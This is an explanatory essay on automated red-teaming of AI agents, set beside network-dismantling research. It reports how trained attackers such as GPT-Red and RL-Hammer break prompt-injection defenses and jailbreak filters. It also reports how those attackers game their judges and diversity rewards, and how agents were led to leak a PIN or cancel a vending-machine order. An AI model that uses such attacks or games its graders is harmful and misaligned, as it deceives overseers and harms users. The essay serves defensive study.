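| What it may do | Remove any node that is left | Write any text in the place it controls |
| How testers score damage | They count the largest component | A program, a person or another model decides, and can be wrong |
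| What a trial costs | A short calculation on a copy of the network | A full run of the target, and sometimes the risk of a ban |
| Which attacks are valid | Any removal within the budget | Only those that a real attacker could carry out |
| Good untrained rivals | CoreHD, BPD, recomputed betweenness | Human red-teamers, and models that testers prompt to attack but don't train for it |

### No map and no list of moves

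GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of the web page, file or tool result that it may change. It can then send the target a limited number of trial attacks. It sometimes receives a record of everything the target did in response, and often how likely the target was to write each word. The attacker in *PISmith* (2026) learns from a simpler signal, a reward of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't.

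An attacker with a map of a network can calculate the effect of removing a node before removing it. Access to a language model's weights helps an attacker much less. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that GCG, an automated method that uses the weights to optimise an attack's wording, succeeded on 32% of test goals against a small Llama model. The paper's own attacker, RL-Hammer, learned only from which attacks had worked and reached 100%.

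The main difference is that CoreHD can score every remaining node in a network and remove the best one, while nobody has a comparable score for the next word of a prompt. The attacker has to rely on a language model to suggest promising text, and training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker happens to try. The number of possible attacks matters less. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens, but CoreHD can handle a network of 1,000 nodes, which has about 10^301 possible sets of nodes.

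This makes early training difficult. Chen, Zhang and Tramer point out in *Learning to Inject* that randomly chosen text almost never triggers a successful injection. PISmith and RL-Hammer both build on GRPO, a training method in which the attacker writes several attacks for the same goal and learns from the differences in their rewards. If one attack in 1,000 works, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. When a group contains no success, all its rewards are 0 and the attacker learns nothing from it. By contrast, an attacker that removes nodes from a network gets a number to learn from after every removal.

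RL-Hammer gets around this by training against an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for breaking only one. Tricks that work on the easy target occasionally work on the hard one too, which gives the attacker its first rewards there. With the hard target alone, the attacker's reward stayed close to zero.

### Learning from each attempt

Recomputing node scores after each removal helps on networks. In the *NetBreaker* benchmark, Yang and colleagues found a median removal fraction of 0.234 for static betweenness and 0.103 for recomputed betweenness, although the recomputed version finished on fewer networks.

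OpenAI ran a similar comparison on language models. It gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the target, either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which the attacker could read each reply before writing the next attack. The attacker broke more targets with the same number of queries when it worked in sequence, and the advantage was largest when it had many queries. Both cases used the same model, so the gain came from using the replies, not from reinforcement learning.

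An attacker can need far fewer questions if it uses each answer to choose the next one. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, the target was guarding a four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing down the range. Halving the range each time takes at most 14 answers, whereas guessing PINs one by one may take 10,000.

Each node removal is permanent and adds to the damage, whereas GPT-Red's trial attacks are drafts that OpenAI discards before scoring the final version. The trial attacks therefore have no obvious counterpart to the area under the curve, and their natural budget is the number of queries. Attacks that build up over several messages are closer to node removal, because each message changes the conversation for the next one.

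Queries can also be expensive. RL-Hammer trained on 310 goals, with eight attacks per goal in each of 40 passes, or about 99,000 attacks. Its designers say these queries are the main cost of training, and warn that an AI provider may notice them and ban the attacker. A company testing its own model doesn't risk a ban, but it still has to pay for the runs.

### Practice targets and fair rivals

Tian and colleagues trained MIND on small artificial networks and then used it on much larger real ones. Attackers of language models can also train on one model and attack another, but their success depends heavily on how similar the models are. RL-Hammer was trained on the smaller of two Meta-SecAlign models, which Meta's researchers built to resist prompt injection. It then succeeded on 99% of test goals against the larger one but only 11% against GPT-4o. A network tester can check in advance whether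 a new network resembles the training networks, for example by comparing their modularity. It is less clear what to measure to tell whether two language models share a weakness.

Choosing which untrained methods to compare against needs as much care here as it does on networks, where several new methods looked like advances because they weren't compared with recomputed betweenness. RL-Hammer's main comparison includes fixed prompts, GCG and the same language model before training. It doesn't include an untrained model that can revise its attacks after seeing the target's replies, which OpenAI's experiment suggests would be a much stronger attacker. OpenAI's experiment is the better test of what training added, because it gave GPT-5.5, the model from which GPT-Red was trained, the same access to the target as GPT-Red.

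### How an attacker can earn reward without breaking anything

A node in a network is either removed or not, but an automated attacker of AI systems can cheat, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. OpenAI therefore lets GPT-Red edit only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and gives it no reward if the attack breaks the rules. When the goal is to get forbidden content out of a model, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the content and only ask the model to translate it.

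Even a simple grading program can be wrong about whether an attack worked. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied such false wins at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their attacker tries to get past guardrails, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against a set of policies. In each round it writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates from 0 to 1 how well the target complied with its policy, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus that rating. A rating below 0.25 counts as a break.

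#### Leaving out the phone number

In one task, the attacker must hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector correctly finds nothing, but the attacker would still earn a reward. Changing a digit doesn't count as hiding the number either, because the original number is no longer there.

The remedy is to check that the data is present and give no reward if it isn't. The training system already did this by looking for an exact match, but an exact match can reject good attacks, such as one where a name appears in unusual characters that a person can still read. Liu and colleagues therefore compared other checkers on 800 cases from the attacker's own prompts, including Opus 4.8, a general language model, and Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision instead of written text.

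| Checker | Data present, but reported missing | Data missing, but reported present | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% | – |
| Text recognition plus matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 0.32 seconds |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.6 seconds |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.18 seconds |

The earlier check would have rewarded about one in seven attacks that lacked the required data. Rejecting successful attacks is also a problem, because the attacker then learns to avoid methods that work. Opus and Jev are too close in accuracy to tell apart, but Jev took a twentieth of the time.

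#### Breaking the wrong policy

A judge may also reward the attacker for a failure other than the one it was meant to cause. In an invented example from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The target reveals someone's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success. The leak may be a real problem, but it doesn't show whether the target follows the policy being tested, and rewarding it would train the attacker towards the wrong goal.

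The bank's policy-specific scorers already receive the goal and reject breaks that they attribute to something else, but the judge can still get this wrong. The researchers found 274 cases in which Opus, acting as the judge, had recorded a break although its own explanation pointed to some other bad behaviour. One researcher checked these by hand and confirmed that the attack had missed its goal every time. Jev rejected 223 of these false wins (81%) and accepted the other 51.

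Jev's general strictness explains part of this result. In a broader sample, it rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus recorded, presumably including some real ones. But it rejected the confirmed false wins more than twice as often, so it seems to detect many of Opus's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Laya, to reproduce Opus's decisions, and its agreement with Opus rose from 53% to 92%. Laya is cheaper to run as a judge but not necessarily more accurate, since it may repeat Opus's mistakes. They report no result for Laya on the 274 false wins.

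The study can't show how common false wins are, because the researchers picked cases that already looked suspicious. They also worked only with recorded attacks, so it remains unknown whether the attacker had learned to seek out false wins, or whether a better judge would produce a better attacker.

#### Which mistakes will the attacker find?

Testing a judge on a few examples may make it look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with people on 80% of a small set of software projects, which the researchers had used to tune it. On the full set, it agreed with them on only 52%.

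A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't show which of its mistakes a trained model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied this in mathematics, with one model answering problems and another judging the answers. Some judges accept a lone opening bracket as a correct solution. For each such trick, the researchers multiplied how often the model used it before training by how often the judge accepted it. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time scores 1.2%, while one that appears in 0.4% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time scores only 0.36%.

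The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In those 12, the first trick to spread was always the one with the highest product, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The researchers had taught the model these tricks first, because it almost never used them otherwise. Still, the result suggests that a red-teamer should test a judge on the kinds of text the attacker tends to write, as well as on a standard list of tricks.

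The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training formula helps to explain why. In Liu and colleagues' version, the weight of each attack is

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

Suppose each of the 12 attacks on a goal earns either 0 or 1. A win gets a weight of about 2.4 if it is the only one and about 0.8 if it is one of six, so a false win has about three times as much influence when it is the only win. If the same holds in red-teaming, false wins will distort training most when the target is robust and real wins are rare.

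### Many attacks can do the same damage

A tester who finds one good attack may have missed others that are just as good. On the line of seven nodes from earlier, an attacker can leave no piece larger than two nodes by removing nodes 3 and 5, 3 and 6, or 2 and 5. If a tester reports only 3 and 6 and the owner protects those two, the attacker can still remove 2 and 5. An owner who knows all three pairs can protect 3 and 5 instead, which blocks all three attacks.

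Musciotto and Miccichè (2023), in *Exploring the landscape of dismantling strategies based on the community structure*, found the same thing on much larger networks. Their method divides the network into communities, removes the node with the most links to other communities and then repeats both steps. The division is partly random, so each run can produce a different list of removed nodes. They ran the method 30 times on each of 20 networks of film actors, one for each year from 1990 to 2009, the largest with 35,287 nodes. The area under the curve typically varied by less than 1% between runs on the same network.

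All the runs removed the biggest hubs early and in nearly the same order. The differences were mostly among nodes with about two to six links. This fits the results of Braunstein and colleagues, whose near-optimal sets also overlapped only in part. A single list may therefore be a good guide to the main hubs but a poor one to the less obvious nodes. The choice of method still matters, since another way of finding communities increased the area by 22% on the 2009 network.

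Musciotto and Miccichè consider several lists useful because some nodes may be hard or impossible to reach. In *Exploring diverse solutions in network dismantling with generative model*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce many good removal sets, because most existing methods give only one.

Someone testing an AI model has an even stronger reason to want a varied list, because the owner will often train the model on whatever the tester finds. OpenAI warns that models quickly learn to resist the patterns in a limited set of attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. For example, RL-Hammer learned in one training run to surround its request with polite thanks, and in another to order the target to drop its original task. A defense against such orders may not stop the polite requests.

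Trained attackers don't produce this variety by default. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that even methods designed for variety often settle on a few kinds of attack, because once an attacker finds one that reliably earns reward, training does little to push it towards others. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker trained with a reward for differing from its earlier attempts. This brought the variety of its prompt injections close to what a model produces when testers prompt it once.

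Attackers can game a reward for variety too. When RL-Hammer's designers rewarded it for using different words, it changed capitalisation and phrasing. When they rewarded differences in meaning, it put an irrelevant question before the same request, such as why people in ancient civilisations wore socks to bed. It also fooled a language model that rated how similar the attacks were, lowering the average rating from 0.96 to 0.01, although the designers could see that the underlying attack hadn't changed.

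Training RL-Hammer from different random seeds worked better and produced strategies that really were different. A tester can therefore train several attackers separately and have people sort the successful attacks by how they work, instead of relying on a similarity score.

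## Do trained attackers find more failures than people and fixed tests?

Trained attackers usually find more failures than people and fixed tests do. In results OpenAI published in July 2026, its trained attacker GPT-Red broke 84% of test scenarios, while people broke 13%. Automated search has also broken many defenses that had passed fixed tests. But an untrained model becomes much stronger if it can try an attack, read the reply and try again, so training explains only part of GPT-Red's lead. The human figure also depends heavily on how testers count attempts.

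### The first trained attackers

Perez and colleagues set out the basic method in 2022. One language model writes attacks, the tester runs them on the target, and an evaluator picks out the ones that worked. The simplest version generates many attacks and keeps the successes. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues explain in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) that more sophisticated versions also use the evaluator's judgments to train the attacker.

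Later designers added rewards for variety, including Hong and colleagues (2024), who called their approach curiosity-driven red-teaming, and Beutel and colleagues (2024). Most of this work tried to make a chatbot produce offensive or dangerous text and used a safety filter to determine whether an attack had succeeded. Attackers can pursue many more goals against agents that can send emails or change files.

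### Defenses that had passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce forbidden content. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used an automated search that involves no training against eight of the defenses. A language model writes new attacks after seeing some of the earlier ones and how the target responded. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the program keeps strong and varied attacks to build on. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

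The table shows results for two target models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times.

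| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A tester who used only that attack would have found nothing to fix and could not have told which defenses helped. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the undefended scenarios and showed that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped somewhat, while PromptGuard did not.

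However, this fixed test was weak because it used a single attack template, whereas the search could make up to 800 attempts and learn from each. The search rarely needed that many. On undefended Gemini, half of its successes took 13 queries or fewer, and the median for the hardest combination in the study was 110.

Knowing how a defense works also helped. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

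#### Where the researchers trained the attacker

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against four other defenses. In each session, the attacker made five attempts, receiving the target's output and a score after each one, and its best attempt counted. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and used the scores to update the attacker's weights.

The trained attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against a defense called RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. These results can't show whether training works better than search, because the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best for each defense and didn't run both methods on the same defense. Against RPO they also tried GCG, the older method that uses the target's weights, which succeeded in 96% of cases.

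The clearest sign that training helped comes from attacks on Data Sentinel, a defense that hides a secret instruction in a test prompt to check whether outside text can distract the model. Early in training, the target immediately refused the attacker's simple attempts. Later, the attacker found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense. The attacker had five attempts and the same kind of feedback throughout training, so the improvement came from changes to its weights.

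### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

But the search ran only once per scenario, while the human group had up to several hundred participants. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. A single run was therefore about as good as a strong individual, but far behind the whole group. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to narrow the gap, because the search's results varied a lot from run to run.

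Success rates per attempt are a poor way to compare people with machines. Many contestants were beginners, and some may have submitted attempts in bulk. The rates can also make a defense look harmful. In one task, people succeeded in 29% of attempts against an undefended Gemini model and in 44% when the Spotlighting defense was on. This increase may reflect who was attacking and how often they reused a winning attack more than any effect of the defense.

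### What people achieved in the 2025 challenge

OpenAI later used a larger contest, held in late 2025, as the setting for its comparison. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

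Each contestant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep the user from noticing it in the agent's reply. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers would usually know less.

They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The contest therefore gives several very different answers to the question of how often people succeed:

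| What to count | Human success |
|---|---|
| All attempts, all models | 3.2% |
| Attacks submitted for judging, all models | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, most resistant model | 35.1% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, least resistant models | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded, but people still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that people were running out of working attacks.

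A few people produced many of the successful attacks. One contestant supplied all 63 attacks in a family that worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios with only small changes. A company that hires a handful of testers might easily not hire the one person who would have found that family.

#### Stored attacks make a better fixed test when they are recent

Attacks collected from people can make a much stronger fixed test than a single template. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. A test built from these attacks reached success rates near 100% on all the agents in the study.

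Dziemian and colleagues built a similar test from 2,679 successful attacks and ran it on all 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

The attacks that had originally broken strong models were the most useful. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus. A tester who can store only a few attacks should therefore take them from the most resistant models. The tester should also run each one several times, because many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had broken.

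### GPT-Red against people and an untrained model

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models.

GPT-Red can test drafts on the target and use a computer terminal to organise its work. In one example, it wrote a short program that ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked only once, and GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

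To compare its own models with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios from the 2025 challenge, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. It removed the human attacks and had the models write new attacks on GPT-5.1.

| Attacker | Can test drafts on the target? | Trained to attack? | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, during the contest | No | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | No | About the same as people |
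| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Clearly higher |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84% |

The two GPT-5.5 rows differ only in access to the target, so the difference between their results is the gain from search. The last two rows show the gain from training. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 even with the same number of test queries, so it had learned to write better attacks or make better use of the replies. It also tended to make more queries when it could, so it had also learned to search for longer.

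#### What does the 13% measure?

According to OpenAI's web page, people succeeded in 13% of scenarios. This figure probably reflects how often a typical human attack worked, because OpenAI's paper describes the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. It can't be the share of scenarios that contestants collectively broke in the original challenge, since Dziemian and colleagues report that even the most resistant model was broken in 35% of them. The 13% is close to the 12.8% of submitted attacks that succeeded in the contest, but this may be a coincidence, because the 12.8% covers all 13 models.

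GPT-Red's 84% would then be the result for an attacker that could refine its drafts, while the human 13% would be an average over people of very different skill. Contestants as a group broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of scenarios, and they had less time with it than with the other models because it was added only in the second wave. GPT-Red probably still beats the whole group, but by less than the gap between 84% and 13%.

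The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is the better evidence that training works. It doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI controlled the attempts on both sides.

#### Harder tasks and a real target

OpenAI also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten new data-theft tasks. The target was a coding agent running on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. The attackers could choose which task to work on next and use what they had learned from earlier ones. OpenAI ran each attacker three times.

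The untrained model did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also needed less text to reach the same number of successes. The test was small, with ten tasks and three runs, but the pattern is plausible because a capable model can find easy attacks by trial and error, so training adds little on those tasks. Comparing the models only on easy targets could therefore make training look pointless.

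In another trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a test, but not that training was necessary, because OpenAI doesn't report how a person or an untrained model would have done.

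#### What people may still find

OpenAI notes that its result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything. People may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The challenge couldn't test this fully, because its designers had already decided where the attacker could write and what harm to cause. This is like choosing which nodes to remove from a network after someone else has decided what counts as damage.

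Within those limits, people and the trained attacker sometimes found the same kind of attack. OpenAI describes one of GPT-Red's discoveries as a new class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. The contestants had evidently found it too. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3%.

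A trained attacker can also find weaknesses after people's stored attacks have stopped working. OpenAI reran the human attacks from the challenge on its later model GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. GPT-Red's attempts in the same scenarios still sometimes succeeded, though less than 4% of the time.

### Does training help with new goals?

The challenge's scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but OpenAI had trained it on a wide range of tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether a small model with much narrower training can also attack goals it has never seen.

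The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 goals. Most involved getting a chatbot to write insults, slurs or other offensive text. A larger model turned each goal into specific requests, ways to disguise them and a checklist for judging the replies. The attacker scored 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for badly formatted output.

The researchers then tried it on different goals, such as getting the target to write malware or code that relies on nonexistent software packages. The trained and untrained versions received the same detailed instructions and didn't see the target's replies before writing, so any improvement came from training, not search.

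| Goals | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training more than doubled the attacker's success rate on familiar goals but added only 8.5 percentage points on new ones. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals. On some new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests the attacker was becoming too specialised. MIND and FINDER have a similar problem on networks unlike those they were trained on.

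The gap between familiar and new goals may be smaller than it looks, because a language model scored attempts at the familiar goals, while programs that search for specific patterns scored attempts at the new ones. Some of these programs missed malicious code because the target had written it in a form their patterns didn't cover. For a few goals, every attacker scored zero because the automatically generated instructions no longer matched what the program searched for. Each result also comes from a single training run.

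#### More success without more variety

The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by comparing the attacks' meanings, and found that training alone did not increase it.

They then added a reward for attacks that differed from a stored set. In one configuration, this made the attacks more varied and more successful on new goals, but slightly less successful on familiar ones. In the configuration that had otherwise worked best, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. Such a reward may still be worthwhile, but a tester would need to check the result each time.

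The number of goals also affected how the attacker behaved. When the researchers trained it on one goal at a time, with a pattern-matching program as the judge, its attacks were simpler and it exploited the judge more often. They saw few signs of this when they trained it on many goals with a separate checklist for each.

### Planning a conversation

The attackers so far mostly write one attack at a time, even when they have tested earlier drafts. An attack spread over a conversation takes planning, as removing nodes from a network does, because a harmless question can make a later request more likely to succeed.

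*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) divides this task between two models. One reads the conversation and chooses an approach, such as a persona to adopt, and the other writes a message that carries it out. This is called hierarchical reinforcement learning.

After each exchange, the planning model's reward is

harm score of the reply − harm score of the attacker's message

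The harm score is a safety filter's estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe. If an openly harmful message scores 0.8 and the reply scores 0.9, the reward is the difference, only 0.1. If a harmless-looking message scores 0.1 and the reply scores 0.6, the reward is 0.5. The formula therefore favours messages that a filter would probably let through. The planning model also learns to predict rewards from later exchanges, so it can choose an opening message that brings no immediate reward.

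A score for a whole message doesn't show which words mattered, so the writing model needs more detailed feedback. The basic method is to blank out one token, recalculate the score and treat the difference as that token's contribution. The writing model is also rewarded for staying close to the chosen approach.

Belaire and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on recent benchmarks. They also gave the target model the whole conversation. Some earlier tests withheld that history, which can inflate the attacker's success rate because the target can't detect that the requests are escalating.

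### Learning which human ideas to combine

A tester can use a trained attacker together with attacks written by people. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes Adaptive Instruction Composition, a method from the bank Capital One that learns how to combine material people have already collected.

The collection contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 ways to disguise them. Pairing one request with two disguises gives more than 8 trillion combinations. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random and had a language model turn them into attacks. Capital One's researchers replaced the random choice with a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that chooses among options and updates its predictions based on whether the choice worked. Unlike the conversation planner, it doesn't account for how one choice affects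 later ones.

The bandit has only about 2,200 adjustable parameters. It can handle so many combinations because it represents requests and disguises by their meaning, so one success raises its estimate for similar combinations it hasn't tried. A single setting controls how often it explores new areas rather than returning to ones that have worked.

Over 10,000 trials, the bandit more than doubled the success rate of random combination on each of three open-weight models. It also succeeded with a wider range of requests, so a higher success rate didn't mean less variety here. A bandit trained on one model worked on another without retraining.

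Random choice is a weak baseline, as it is on networks, and most of the attacks were judged by a safety filter, which can make mistakes. Each set of 10,000 trials also took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time. But the method suggests that much of the benefit of learning may be available without training a large attacker like GPT-Red, at least when people have already collected good material for the method to use.

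## What changes when the network repairs, rewires or hides itself?

On the line of seven nodes, removing the middle node leaves two pieces of three. Suppose a defender may add one link after each removal. The defender can then link node 3 to node 5, which reconnects the six remaining nodes. Removing node 2 or node 7 also ends with six connected nodes, because removing a node from a line leaves at most two pieces, and one link can join them. If the defender joins the pieces end to end, the result is another line, so the same is true of the next removal. Every order of removals then gives the same curve, so ranking the nodes doesn't help the attacker.

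The ranking becomes useful again when repair is slower than attack. In the table, the attacker can remove one, two or three nodes before the defender adds one link.

| Removals before the repair | Well-chosen nodes | Largest piece before the repair | Largest piece after it | Largest piece after it, if the attacker takes nodes from one end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
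| 3 | 2, 4 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

*Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a criminal network mapped by the Brazilian Federal Police, makes the same point in terms of recovery time. A network takes a characteristic time to settle after an attack, and police who strike again before it settles can treat it as static. Rankings from networks that don't respond to attack, such as those in *NetBreaker*, are therefore most useful to a fast attacker.

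### Planning against the best reply

Repair can also change which node is the best to remove. In the nine-node network, where a centre joins two hubs with three outer nodes each, removing the centre leaves two pieces of four nodes, which one new link joins into a piece of eight. Removing a hub leaves a piece of five and three single nodes, so one new link can make a piece of at most six. The attacker should therefore remove a hub if the network can add a link afterwards, even though removing the centre does more damage without repair.

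In general, the attacker looks for the removal v that leaves the smallest largest component after the defender's best reply r:

min over v of max over r of L(G − v + r)

Here G is the network and L is the size of its largest component. In a longer attack the two sides alternate, and the attacker has to reason this way at every turn, as a chess player does. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* (2013) uses this alternation as its general model. An adversary deletes or adds a node, and after each deletion a healing algorithm may add links and drop old ones.

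Checking every reply soon takes a lot of computation. On a sparse network of 1,000 nodes, each of the 1,000 possible removals has nearly 500,000 possible replies, or about 500 million combinations for a single exchange. But a hand-made rule can sometimes give the best reply directly. If the defender has one link to add, it should join the two largest pieces, so the attacker can remove the node that leaves those two pieces with the smallest combined size. A trained attacker might help with the harder problem of planning several exchanges ahead, but FINDER and MIND were trained only on networks that never respond.

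Operations researchers call this an attacker-defender model. The attacker chooses what to destroy, and the defender then runs what is left as well as possible, for example by rerouting power. A defender-attacker-defender model adds an earlier stage, in which the defender spends a limited budget on protection. The table applies both models to the nine-node network, allowing the attacker one removal.

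| Nodes protected beforehand | Attacker's best choice and largest piece, no repair | Attacker's best choice and largest piece, one link added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Centre, 4 | A hub, 6 |
| Centre | A hub, 5 | A hub, 6 |
| Both hubs | Centre, 4 | Any other node, 8 |

The best use of a protection budget depends on what the defender can do after the attack. A defender who can't repair the network should protect the centre. If repair is possible, the defender should protect both hubs, which keeps all eight remaining nodes connected. Protecting the centre achieves nothing in that case, and neither does protecting only one hub, because the attacker takes the other.

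When researchers can solve such a model exactly, they don't need to train an attacker, because the solution includes the worst attack. On larger systems they have to search for it, as Pan and colleagues did when they trained an attacker against power-grid operators that could reroute power between attacks.

### Criminal networks after arrests

Much of the evidence on rewiring comes from police work. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) combined Dutch police intelligence with computer simulations and found that criminal networks might even become "stronger" after targeted attacks.

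In their simulations, people who had worked with a removed member looked for a replacement through their contacts. They might prefer someone well connected or socially close, or pick a candidate at random. According to *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025), this reduced the average shortest path between members, because the new links tended to join people who had been further apart. In the seven-node line, for example, node 1 starts six steps from node 7. After the attacker removes node 4 and the defender links nodes 3 and 5, it is five steps away.

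Duijn and colleagues argue that shorter paths also put the criminals at risk, because a more efficient network is less secure and gives the police new openings. They recommend intervening early, before the network has organised itself to resist disruption, and expect success to take a long time.

Later studies also found that immediate damage is a poor guide to lasting damage. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* simulated nine ways of disrupting a real street gang and five ways it might recover. Removing the most central or highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but in the long run the networks became more compact. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a simulation, also based on Dutch police data, in which people have roles such as broker, financier or transporter. Arresting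 key people could break up the network, but it regrouped instead of collapsing.

A good fixed rule can still work on a network that adapts. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compared random removal with five ways of choosing whom to remove, with and without adaptation. Three used the network's structure, choosing people by degree, by betweenness or by cut-set, a group whose removal splits the network. The other two targeted people with money or with the chemicals needed to make the drug. When the network adapted, it could replace a removed person with someone who had the missing skill. Removing people by betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps.

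The best method may also depend on the size of the attack. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) uses a simulation built from 16,847 drug deals between 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing structurally important users worked well on a large scale. When the attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more deals and buyers. The researchers measured trade as well as structure, and a buyer who is still connected may decide not to buy.

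These comparisons show that recovery can change the value of an attack. Because they tested only fixed strategies and no trained attackers, they don't show whether a learned policy would account for recovery better than a betweenness-based strategy.

### Networks built to heal

Engineers can design a network to repair itself. In *Picking up the Pieces*, Saia and Trehan (2008) present the DASH algorithm, which adds links among the neighbours of each deleted node. They prove that the surviving nodes stay connected even if an adversary eventually deletes every node. A trained attacker, the hand-made method CoreHD and random removal would therefore all leave a largest component of the same size after the same number of removals.

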